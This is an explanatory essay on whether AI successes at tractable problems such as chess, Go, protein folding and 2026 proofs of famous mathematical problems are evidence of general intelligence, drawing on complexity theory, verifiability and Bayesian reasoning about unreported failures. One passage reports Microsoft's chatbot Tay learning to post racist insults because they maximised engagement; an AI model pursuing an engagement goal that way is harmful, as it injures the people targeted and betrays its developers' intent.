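# Whether success on tractable specific problems is evidence about general intelligence, and the charge that AI-risk thinkers misjudge tractability

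## The question and the people who dispute it

Artificial intelligence systems have matched or beaten skilled people at chess, at Go, at predicting the structure of proteins and, in 2026, at research mathematics. People disagree about whether each success is a sign that machines are getting close to general intelligence, meaning the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Those who doubt it think a machine can become very good at one kind of problem without getting any closer. Much of the argument concerns writers who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Their critics say they badly misjudge how hard general intelligence is.

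A mathematical proof from September 2026 drew both reactions within a week. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that one of its internal systems had settled a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The question, open for roughly 90 years, was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. The proof describes a flow that does. The Clay Mathematics Institute included the question among its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a million dollars offered for each solution.

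According to OpenAI's account, quoted at length in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the effort began with a rumour on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved. The company set its agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) to work on all the open ones, and about 88 hours later they had a proof. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. According to Metz, in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, there were 10,000 agents, and OpenAI's researchers carried key ideas from one team of agents to another.

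The proof seems to be right, with some loose ends. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed it to be technically correct, but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen still thinks that the code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. And the proof appears to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole, as Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*

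In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, concluded from the news of those weeks that the Singularity "has already started". The Singularity is the supposed point at which AI begins to improve itself beyond human prediction. As a test, Aaronson imagined sending the news back twenty years, and he thinks his younger self would have agreed that it looked like the beginning.

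The blogger Jay Kruer considered the same proof and did not change his mind. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (2026), he argues that pure mathematics is the best case there will ever be for such systems. The theorem already states exactly what counts as success, mathematicians have spent decades auditing that statement, and Lean rejects wrong answers. Most work lacks these advantages, so someone has to write down precisely what a good result would be, which can take more effort than doing the job. Kruer's anecdotal figure is that a typical processor project employs about three engineers on specification and validation for every one on design. He also holds that current models generalise well only to tasks very close to the ones in their training.

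Neither man doubts the theorem. They differ over what else a system that can prove it is likely to be able to do.

In October, OpenAI released hundreds of further mathematical results from an internal model alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems solved out of about 4,000 attempted, or roughly 9 per cent. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which, as Leech and colleagues point out, rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents for each. The success rate was low, but each success cost far less than the $15 million or more that Aaronson gives for the September proof.

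In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, declined to say whether the October system was a real step towards general intelligence or a clever combination of Lean and artificial training data with no generality. He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture, the training, or the failure rate. His complaint about the failure rate was hasty, since the release included figures on attempted problems. The architecture and training matter more for his question, and OpenAI has still not disclosed them.

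Two more claims of this size followed. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound, and on 10 November a committee of five physicists accepted it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. Reports differ on how far outsiders have checked the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists have certified it. Three days later, the same newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the statement in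 the code is the real hypothesis.

In all three famous cases, the machine started from an approach that a person had developed or chosen. The Navier–Stokes proof built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, the Yang–Mills proof built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis himself before Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me". The astrophysicist Adam Frank makes the general point in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026) that people supplied both the problems and the history of work on them. This means the machines did less on their own, but it doesn't settle much about how general their intelligence is, because human mathematicians also start from other people's work.

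### Some terms

Here, a *narrow success* is a machine matching or beating skilled people at one specified kind of problem. The Navier–Stokes proof counts, although "one kind of problem" can cover a narrow or a very broad range. A chess program plays a single game, while the October results fall in most of the broad areas of mathematics. General intelligence, as defined above, is a matter of degree, and the definition doesn't require a specific moment at which a system becomes generally intelligent.

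Many writers treat artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as something that somebody will or won't build, but they define it differently. People tend to define it by what they want or fear from it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has always wanted to build autonomous agents that operate much like living beings in the world, and he uses AGI in that sense in his essay on AI predictions (Brooks 2017). According to Kruer, investors have invested in AGI as a drop-in replacement for most office workers. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a 2015 post, offers a third idea, that the human capacity to reason abstractly over mathematical models is already, in principle, fully general.

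The relevance of the Navier–Stokes proof depends on which of these definitions is used. The proof is highly relevant if general intelligence is abstract mathematical reasoning, and almost irrelevant if it is the ability to exist independently in the physical world. If the standard is an office worker, the proof's relevance depends on how much supervision the system needs on ordinary jobs. The dispute is therefore partly about definitions, but Aaronson and Kruer would still expect different things of next year's models if they agreed on every definition.

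In psychology, a *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that ignores some information in order to reach a judgement with less effort. A traveller uses one when she picks the fuller of two restaurants without reading the menus or reviews. A *bias* is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as the laws of probability. If coach parties always fill the restaurant by the station, and she always overrates it as a result, her rule has produced a bias, though the same rule may work very well in the next town. Whether her judgement counts as biased also depends on the standard used, and people can disagree about whether that standard is the right one.

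### Seventy years of celebrated successes

AI programs have worked on mathematics from the start. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In the same decade Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in recognising images. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* ranks the Navier–Stokes proof alongside Deep Blue and AlexNet. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Attention then moved to large language models, which learn by predicting text and progressed from conversation to writing software and proving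 theorems. Aaronson sees AlphaGo as the first sign of the Singularity he describes, but someone else could start the list in 1956 or not treat these results as a single list.

### The AI-risk thinkers

This critique is aimed mainly at Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the community around the website LessWrong. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on how to keep very capable AI from doing harm. Bostrom, a philosopher, brought the same worry to a wide audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Both argue that a machine much more capable than people could pursue goals disastrous for humanity and would be very hard to control.

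They have close links with bias research. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, with Yudkowsky as a principal contributor. Its aim was to learn what psychologists had found about errors of judgement and to make fewer of them. LessWrong grew out of it in 2009. Its founding texts are a long series of essays by Yudkowsky, which readers call the sequences, that teach probability and the psychology of error alongside arguments about AI. Much of that psychology goes back to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who from the early 1970s documented how people's intuitive judgements depart from the laws of probability. Yudkowsky's chapter in a 2008 volume co-edited by Bostrom describes how such biases distort judgements of global risks.

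Members of the community disagree with one another. Hanson has long disputed Yudkowsky's expectations about AI. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, written by someone who had been running a reading group on the sequences, complains that Yudkowsky and Bostrom draw firm conclusions from thought experiments when they should be testing models against the world. In the comments, one member replied that worry about AI is itself an attempt to work out the implications of known facts, and only takes them further than the critic thinks sensible.

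### Three charges

The most familiar charge is that AI-risk thinkers infer too much from narrow successes. Brooks made a version of it in 2017, aimed at a wider group than LessWrong. One of his seven errors of AI prediction is confusing performance with competence. We usually judge a person's general competence by how well they do a particular task, but a machine may do the task well and have very little of the related competence a person would have. Brooks also argues that we cannot see the limits of technology far beyond our own. Isaac Newton, handed an iPhone, would have no way of guessing that it needs recharging, and people who argue about future AI tend to credit it with unlimited powers for the same reason.

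This charge needs evidence that the people accused rested their case on narrow successes. The 2015 post accuses them of nearly the opposite, reasoning with hardly any data. The two complaints could be true of different arguments, but they can't both fully explain the same belief.

A separate charge is that studying the psychology of bias leads people to underrate how hard it is to build a general intelligence. Research on bias catalogues the ways human rules of thumb go wrong. Critics argue that someone immersed in this research comes to see the rules as defects, and intelligence as the correct reasoning that remains without them, which a clean program on fast enough hardware ought to deliver. But if the rules are how a mind with little time and information copes with a world too complicated to calculate, removing them leaves most of the problem of building a general intelligence unsolved.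 Anyone who wants to build one must first find those rules or something to replace them.

Critics often make these two charges together, because both are aimed at the same people and both conclude that general intelligence is harder than those people suppose. Yet either charge could be true without the other. Someone can read too much into a chess match without knowing any research on bias, or regard every heuristic as a flaw without concluding anything from chess. The charges also require different evidence. The charge of over-inference depends on how far skill at one task carries over to others in actual machines, and on what these writers concluded from which successes. The charge about heuristics depends on what heuristics do for people, and on how much computation it would take to manage without them.

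The other side charges that sceptics dismiss every success once it has happened. Aaronson calls this a "neverending shell game". He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Clay Millennium problem. Now that it has, he hears that nobody ever denied it could, and that the real test is something else AI has not yet done. He says that he too was wrong about Yudkowsky, and asks only why others haven't updated as he has.

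People did once name things that computers could not do. When the Clay Institute chose its problems in 2000, the Fields medallist Alain Connes described them as "totally inaccessible to computers", as The Week's *Proof* recalls. Brooks observed in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That is long out of date, and even Kruer grants that today's models would far outscore many working engineers on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. But Brooks was describing what programs could do at the time, and he did not promise to change his mind when they improved. Showing that someone moved the goalposts requires comparing the same person's views before and after the event, and Aaronson names no one. Kruer's argument that mathematics is the easy case did appear a week after the proof. Aaronson complains of this timing,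 but it has no bearing on whether the argument is right.

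## What makes a problem tractable

Kruer thinks the Navier–Stokes proof is poor evidence about other kinds of work, because mathematics suits machines unusually well. A problem that defeated mathematicians for a long time, as this one did, can still be easy in other ways.

A problem is *tractable* if it can be solved with a feasible amount of effort, which can be of different kinds. A computer may be able to solve the problem in a reasonable number of steps. A machine may have enough data, or enough feedback on its attempts, to learn how to solve it. Or a research field may be able to solve it in a reasonable number of years. People who call a problem hard often don't say which kind of effort they mean.

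### Computation

Computer scientists ask how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem, n, which might be the number of digits in a number or of cities on a delivery route. Suppose one method needs n² steps and another needs 2ⁿ. At n = 10, the first needs 100 steps and the second 1,024, so both are practical. At n = 100, the first needs 10,000 steps and the second about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a computer running a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

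A method counts as efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class of problems that have an efficient method is called P, for polynomial time. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, admits that this definition has awkward cases. A method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient, but in practice it would be much faster than an "efficient" one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Computer scientists keep the definition because polynomial methods have so often turned out to be fast on real computers.

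NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution efficiently, whether or not it can find one efficiently. A completed Sudoku, for example, is quick to check even if it took a long time to fill in. Every problem in P is also in NP. Essentially all specialists assume that NP also contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. This question, P versus NP, is another of the seven Clay problems. Aaronson's analogy is that if P equaled NP, anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

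An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for all of them. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is one example. Nobody has a fast method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem exactly. Roughgarden's *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) explains that if P and NP differ, every algorithm for such a problem must either get some inputs wrong or take more than polynomial time on some inputs. The problem can still be tractable in practice if the hard inputs are rare, if nobody needs them solved, or if a slightly wrong answer is good enough.

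How hard satisfiability, or SAT, is in practice depends heavily on the inputs. The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once, and it is NP-hard. In a common version, each condition names three variables and holds if at least one of them has the required value. When researchers generate such lists at random, the really hard ones have about 4.25 conditions per variable, according to *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008). With far fewer conditions, a program usually finds one of many solutions quickly, and with far more, it finds a contradiction sooner. Yet engineers solve SAT problems in their work, and used SAT programs to help validate Intel's Core i7 processor. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) attributes this to the fact that lists from industry come from a small and highly structured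 part of all possible lists. The exponential time that programs need on random lists is therefore a poor guide to the time they need on industrial ones.

Judging methods by their worst case can favour the one that works less well in practice. The simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in the 1940s for finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, routinely handles problems with millions of variables. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed inputs on which it takes exponential time. The ellipsoid method never takes exponential time, but it is slower in practice. Clustering, the sorting of data points into coherent groups, is NP-hard in almost every natural version, yet simple programs regularly do it well. Roughgarden suggests that clustering may be hard only when the points form no meaningful groups, in which case nobody needs the best grouping.

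A problem can also become tractable if an approximate answer is acceptable. One simplified model treats a protein as a string of beads on a grid, some of which avoid water. Finding the arrangement with the most contacts between water-avoiding beads is NP-hard. Yet *Protein folding in HP model on hexagonal lattices with diagonals* describes fast methods that guarantee at least a quarter, and later a third, of the maximum number of contacts on a square grid. For many NP-hard problems, however, even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard.

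Chess allows both kinds of leeway. Complexity theorists study it on n × n boards because they measure how the number of steps grows with n, and the standard board always has 64 squares. All known methods for deciding whether White can force a win on an n × n board involve a search that grows at least exponentially, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. But Deep Blue played only on the standard board, and it had to play well enough to beat Kasparov, not perfectly. Anyone who argues that general intelligence is NP-hard also has to say which cases matter and how good the answers must be.

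### Learning

Go suits a learning program about as well as any problem could. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI*, a blog post about the DeepMind program that taught itself the game, lists the reasons. Go is deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result. It is discrete, with a finite set of separate moves, and static, because the board doesn't change while a player thinks. Both players see everything, and the rules are completely known. Each game ends, and the next starts afresh. A computer can simulate a game with very little computation and score the result without human judgment. The post also calls Go "single-agent", which is an odd label for a two-player game, though a program that plays both sides has no outside opponent. On this account, Go is hard only because the number of possible moves is huge.

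Most fighting in Go is also local, so a program can learn a useful pattern of stones once and reuse it anywhere on the board, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Flashcards* (2026).

These properties let a program make its own data. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had studied tens of thousands of human games, while AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played only against itself. Against an equal opponent, even a small discovery affects who wins, so the feedback is immediate. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on robot arms, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A robot arm can learn basic physics in a simulator, but simulators miss the details of how surfaces touch, so learning to screw on a bottle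 cap takes practice with real bottles.

A problem can be tractable without every property on the list. Poker players can't see one another's cards, yet in 2017 the program Libratus beat four professionals, finishing $1.7 million ahead. Lacking a clear score seems to be a bigger obstacle than hidden information. A poker program only has to win money, but a self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and protect human life, and someone must decide how to trade these off. Even a simple goal can lead to bad behavior. Microsoft built its chatbot Tay to engage people on Twitter, and in 2016 it learned to post racist insults because they were very engaging. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

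Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, made the point about scoring into a general rule in 2025. His "verifier's law" is that the easier it is to check the answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A *verifiable task* is one whose answers a computer can check cheaply and reliably, so that a system can train on the result. Wei, an AI researcher, names five properties that help:

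- Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- A computer can check many answers at once.
- The check tracks the quality of the answer closely.
- The check can rank answers as better or worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

His main example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which improves solutions by guessing and checking. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a given size. AlphaEvolve can fit its method so closely to one problem that nothing carries over to the next, which does no harm because people only wanted the solution to that problem.

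People can make a task more verifiable by preparing for it. Reading someone else's program for mistakes is slow, but a good set of test cases lets a computer check any number of attempts. Lean does the same for proofs once someone has stated the theorem correctly. Nobody has anything like it for law. According to AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that lack may be what limits AI in law, since a program can't write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are good. Some ideas are easy to propose but take years to check. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli. A computer could compare the dieters with everyone else in almost no time, but the data would take years to collect.

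Wei's evidence for his law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weak because, as Wei himself notes, it is hard for a benchmark to become popular if it is hard to verify. Researchers have therefore put most of their effort into verifiable tasks, and there are few results on other tasks to compare with. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. This prediction is hard to test because a defender can always say that an unsolved task wasn't possible.

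Factoring has four of Wei's five properties. A computer can multiply large primes to produce endless examples of numbers together with their factors, and it can check any proposed answer with one multiplication. Yet nobody has a practical way, learned or designed, to factor a 400-digit product of two large primes, and much of the cryptography on the internet depends on this. Factoring lacks the fifth property, a way to rank wrong answers, because a guess that is off by one gives no hint of where the real factor is.

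### What AlphaFold learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the task is to work out the shape from the sequence. There was no perfect simulator for this. The 2018 Quanta Magazine article raised the idea of turning the task into a game in which a program would try to beat its own best score. DeepMind's AlphaFold instead learned from structures that other people had already found. According to *Structural biology*, the Protein Data Bank, where laboratories deposit the structures they work out by experiment, held more than 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold2.

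*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that the system could reach high accuracy when trained only on known structures. To improve on this, DeepMind used a trained network to predict around 350,000 more structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained the system again from scratch on both sets. Experimental structures made up only a quarter of the final training data, according to *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research*.

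The data bank contains only structures that somebody has managed to work out, so it isn't a representative sample of proteins. For most of its history, working out a structure usually meant growing a crystal of the protein, and proteins that sit in cell membranes or have no fixed shape are often very hard to crystallise. AlphaFold therefore learned mainly from the proteins that laboratories had found easiest to solve. Adding its own most confident predictions to the training data probably did little to correct this, since those were likely to be for proteins resembling the ones already there. DeepMind and its partners have since released about 200 million predictions, with a confidence score for each amino acid so users can spot doubtful regions, such as those with no fixed shape. But high accuracy on known structures is weaker evidence of accuracy on the kinds of protein that nobody has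 managed to solve.

Protein folding is NP-hard in simplified models, and artificial chains of random amino acids generally don't settle into a single shape. Natural proteins do, because misfolding harms the organism and evolution selects against it. *Computational complexity of the landscape I* describes this as strong evolutionary pressure "to select for best case instances". For some sequences, neither computers nor nature can find the lowest-energy shape in polynomial time, according to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017). AlphaFold learned to predict shapes that nature can reach quickly, which are mostly the ones biologists care about. Its success therefore doesn't mean that machines have a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem.

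### Research

A problem can need very little computation and still take researchers generations to solve. Mathematicians were studying how to tell whether a number is prime long before digital computers existed. By the 1970s they had fast tests with a tiny chance of error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2004 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published the first method that is always right and always runs in polynomial time, which showed that the problem had been in P all along.

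Machines may also be able to learn a task for years before anyone finds out. Researchers had most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, by the 1980s. According to AI as Normal Technology, object recognition was still delayed until about 2012 because no one had thought of running AI on graphics chips until shortly before then.

Whether a problem is tractable also depends on who is working on it and what resources they have. Mathematicians worked on the Navier–Stokes question for decades, and OpenAI's agents then settled the same question within days by building on an approach that people had developed.

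### Moravec's paradox

The best-known rule for predicting which tasks will be hard for machines comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained that seeing and moving draw on a billion years of evolutionary experience encoded in the brain, so people do them without noticing how much is involved. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec believed that it seems difficult only because people haven't yet mastered it.

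In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used the paradox to criticise researchers who measure difficulty by what people find hard. DeepMind researchers had described Go as one of the most challenging domains, and she asked, "Challenging for whom?" She borrowed Marcus's example of charades, which people find easy although it requires acting, language and a grasp of what others are thinking.

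But AI as Normal Technology says that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers mostly ignore these, because the easy ones are dull and the hard ones seem hopeless. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so human and machine difficulty look like opposites. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion caused by choosing cases in a way that is related to the question.

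*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a LessWrong post, attributes the paradox to memory instead. People remember the surprising cases, and the author thinks that how hard a task is for people is hardly related to how hard it is for machines. One commenter suggests that the pattern could arise anyway, because for any one kind of task, the gap between what people find easy and what they find very hard may be tiny compared with the range that machines cover as technology improves. At any given time, a machine would then usually be either far worse or far better than people. If this is right, a task could look hopeless for machines and become trivial for them a few years later, with little warning.

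Something similar happened with computer vision, which people cited as an example of the paradox until the breakthrough of 2012. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year.

Robots are now the usual example. At a conference in December 2025, speakers warned against being dazzled by humanoid robots that could do backflips, since many still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. One speaker, the investor Stephanie Zhan, paraphrased Moravec to explain this, according to Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025). But a backflip also involves movement, so Moravec's original statement doesn't explain why it is easier for robots than climbing stairs. Finn's point about simulators may explain the difference better. A robot doing a backflip mostly has to control its own body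 above a flat floor, while one picking up a glass has to deal with the details of touch that simulators miss.

People can partly predict how hard a problem will be for machines, before anyone has solved it, by looking for data, simulators and ways to check results. In 2018 researchers were already using these features to explain why driving and robot arms would be harder than games. But the features are an imperfect guide. Conversation had no perfect simulator and no clear score, yet language models learned much of it from a huge quantity of text. Before anyone had trained such a model, it was hard to know whether text would be enough.

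### Six problems compared

| Problem | Data | Simulator | Check on answers | How open the situation is | Where machines stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Unlimited, from self-play | Exact | Win, draw or loss | Closed | Ahead of the best people since Deep Blue's era |
| Go | Unlimited, from self-play | Exact | Win or loss | Closed | Ahead of the best people since AlphaGo's era |
| Protein structure | Over 170,000 solved structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 | Approximate, with too many shapes to search | Comparison with experiment, which is slow for new proteins | Mostly closed, though some proteins have no fixed shape | About 200 million predictions released, less certain for disordered regions |
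| Olympiad mathematics | Past problems, plus proofs that machines generate and check | None needed | An answer key, or Lean for formal proofs | Closed once someone has stated the problem | AI systems were proving open research problems by autumn 2026 |
| Driving | Plentiful for ordinary traffic, scarce for rare events | Partial, weak on bad weather and odd events | No single score, since safety, speed and law all count | Open | Driverless cars and trucks already on public roads |
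| Household robotics | Scarce, often needing physical practice | Rough, weak on touch | Often obvious to a person, but slow to collect | Very open, since every home differs | Many humanoids still struggled with stairs or a glass of water in December 2025 |

Machines have done best on the closed problems whose solutions are easy to check, as Wei's law predicts. This is suggestive at most, because anyone choosing six examples today already knows how they turned out.

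Driving fits the pattern least well. In 2021 Mitchell listed several confident predictions of self-driving cars by 2020, none of which had come true. Driverless cars are now on the roads and, according to AI as Normal Technology, are already much safer than human drivers. Companies developed them without a perfect simulator or a single agreed score, but it took a long time. Waymo, one of these companies, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago.

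## When a narrow success counts as evidence

Success at a problem that suits machines, such as Go, is weaker evidence of general intelligence than success at one that doesn't. Probability theory gives a way to work out how much weaker.

### Bayes' rule

*Bayes' rule* is the formula for how far an observation should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10 per cent, for example, means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

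odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a new method of building AI has just succeeded at some task. Before the result, an observer thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the method was general, meaning that it would do well across a wide range of tasks. She thinks a general method would succeed at this task 90 per cent of the time. She also needs to estimate how often a method that isn't general would succeed, which people often leave out. Such a method might use a *shortcut*, which relies on features special to the task and does not carry over to others.

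Suppose the prior odds that a machine's method is general are 1:9, and that a general method would succeed at the task 90 per cent of the time. If a non-general method would succeed 60 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Success then raises the odds to 1.5:9, a probability of about 14 per cent. If a non-general method would succeed only 5 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, and success raises the odds to 18:9, a probability of about 67 per cent. The same success is stronger evidence of generality when a non-general method is less likely to achieve it.

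These figures are invented, and nobody knows the right ones for the Navier–Stokes proof, but they help show where Kruer and Aaronson disagree about it. Kruer in effect thinks a system without much generality could well prove theorems. Aaronson must either think this less likely or have started with a higher opinion of the systems.

The observer also has to know what she means by "general". *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) criticizes researchers for treating benchmark scores as a stand-in for general intelligence, although neither psychologists nor neuroscientists have agreed on what it is. Without a definition, she cannot estimate how often a general method would pass a given test.

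Test designers can try to make shortcuts unlikely to work. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet recommended avoiding tasks for which anyone can generate new training data at will, because a developer could then get a high score through practice. Chess and Go are both such tasks. He also wanted designers to measure how scores on each test relate to success at a range of real tasks.

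Sometimes researchers find the shortcut afterwards, by changing the test. Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* describes a reading test on which AI systems had scored higher than people. Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford added an irrelevant but confusing sentence to each passage. The systems' scores fell, while people did as well as before. The original scores were accurate, but they came from practice on very similar passages.

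### When a second success adds little

Two successes can be far more convincing than one. If a system succeeds at the harder task, where a non-general method would succeed 5 per cent of the time, and at a second task that is just as hard but needs a completely different shortcut, each success multiplies the odds that the system is general by 18. Together they multiply the odds by 324, which raises the observer's probability from 10 per cent to 97 per cent.

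But suppose the same shortcut works on both tasks. A non-general method that passed the first test will then pass the second perhaps 90 per cent of the time, as often as a general method would. The second likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 67 per cent.

Language-model benchmarks are often this similar. According to *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024), a model's score on one usually predicts its score on similar tests of the same task. The prediction is reliable enough that when it fails, researchers suspect that answers to one of the tests leaked into the training data. A model that scores high on one test will therefore probably score high on a similar one, however it got the first score.

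Choosing independent problems is hard even for people who try. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, describes a benchmark of 68 open conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Bloom chose them so that settling one would not immediately settle another. Yet seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom grants that a single insight might solve all seven, though he would find this very surprising. If one did, the seven solutions would be closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

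### Counting the failures

The observer reached 67 per cent by assuming that she would have heard about the result whether or not the method succeeded. Suppose instead that the developers tried it on 20 independent tasks, each as hard as the one in the example, and announced only that at least one had worked. A non-general method fails at all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so it produces at least one success about 64 per cent of the time. A general method is practically certain to produce at least one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6. The probability that the method is general rises from 10 per cent to only about 15 per cent.

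If the developers had instead reported that exactly one of the 20 tasks had worked, that would have refuted the hypothesis, because a method that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would almost never fail at 19 tasks out of 20.

Even one failure is strong evidence that a method is not general. A general method fails at the task 10 per cent of the time and a non-general one 95 per cent of the time, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. After one success and one failure at two such tasks, the observer should think there is about a 17 per cent chance that the method is general.

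Mathematicians have complained throughout 2026 that failed AI attempts go unreported. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026), a Fields medallist who uses these tools himself, wrote that most public evidence about AI's ability in research mathematics has not come from controlled conditions, since "successes are announced and failures are not". He added that developers often don't disclose the number of attempts, the cost, the amount of human help or how much of a solution was already in print. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The success rates that are available are low. AI attempts at Erdős problems recorded in one database had a success rate of 1 to 2 per cent in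 January, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, and the rate for OpenAI's October release was about 9 per cent.

Adamczewski and Bloom tried to avoid this by fixing the list of problems in advance. They gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget per attempt and no human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models settled none. They then let Astra try again, often with more money and different settings, until it had settled five in total. This brought the total cost to more than $220,000, up from roughly $20,000 for the original run. For two of the three additional conjectures, only one attempt in three succeeded. Someone who heard about the five solutions but not the cost or the failed attempts would think much more highly of the system.

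The 66 failures in the original run, though, are only weak evidence that Astra lacks general intelligence. Human mathematicians are generally intelligent, and they had not settled any of the 68 conjectures either. The assumption that a general method succeeds 90 per cent of the time does not hold for problems like these. Both kinds of method would nearly always fail, so each failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A failure is strong evidence only when a general method would probably have succeeded, as people did despite the confusing sentence Jia and Liang added.

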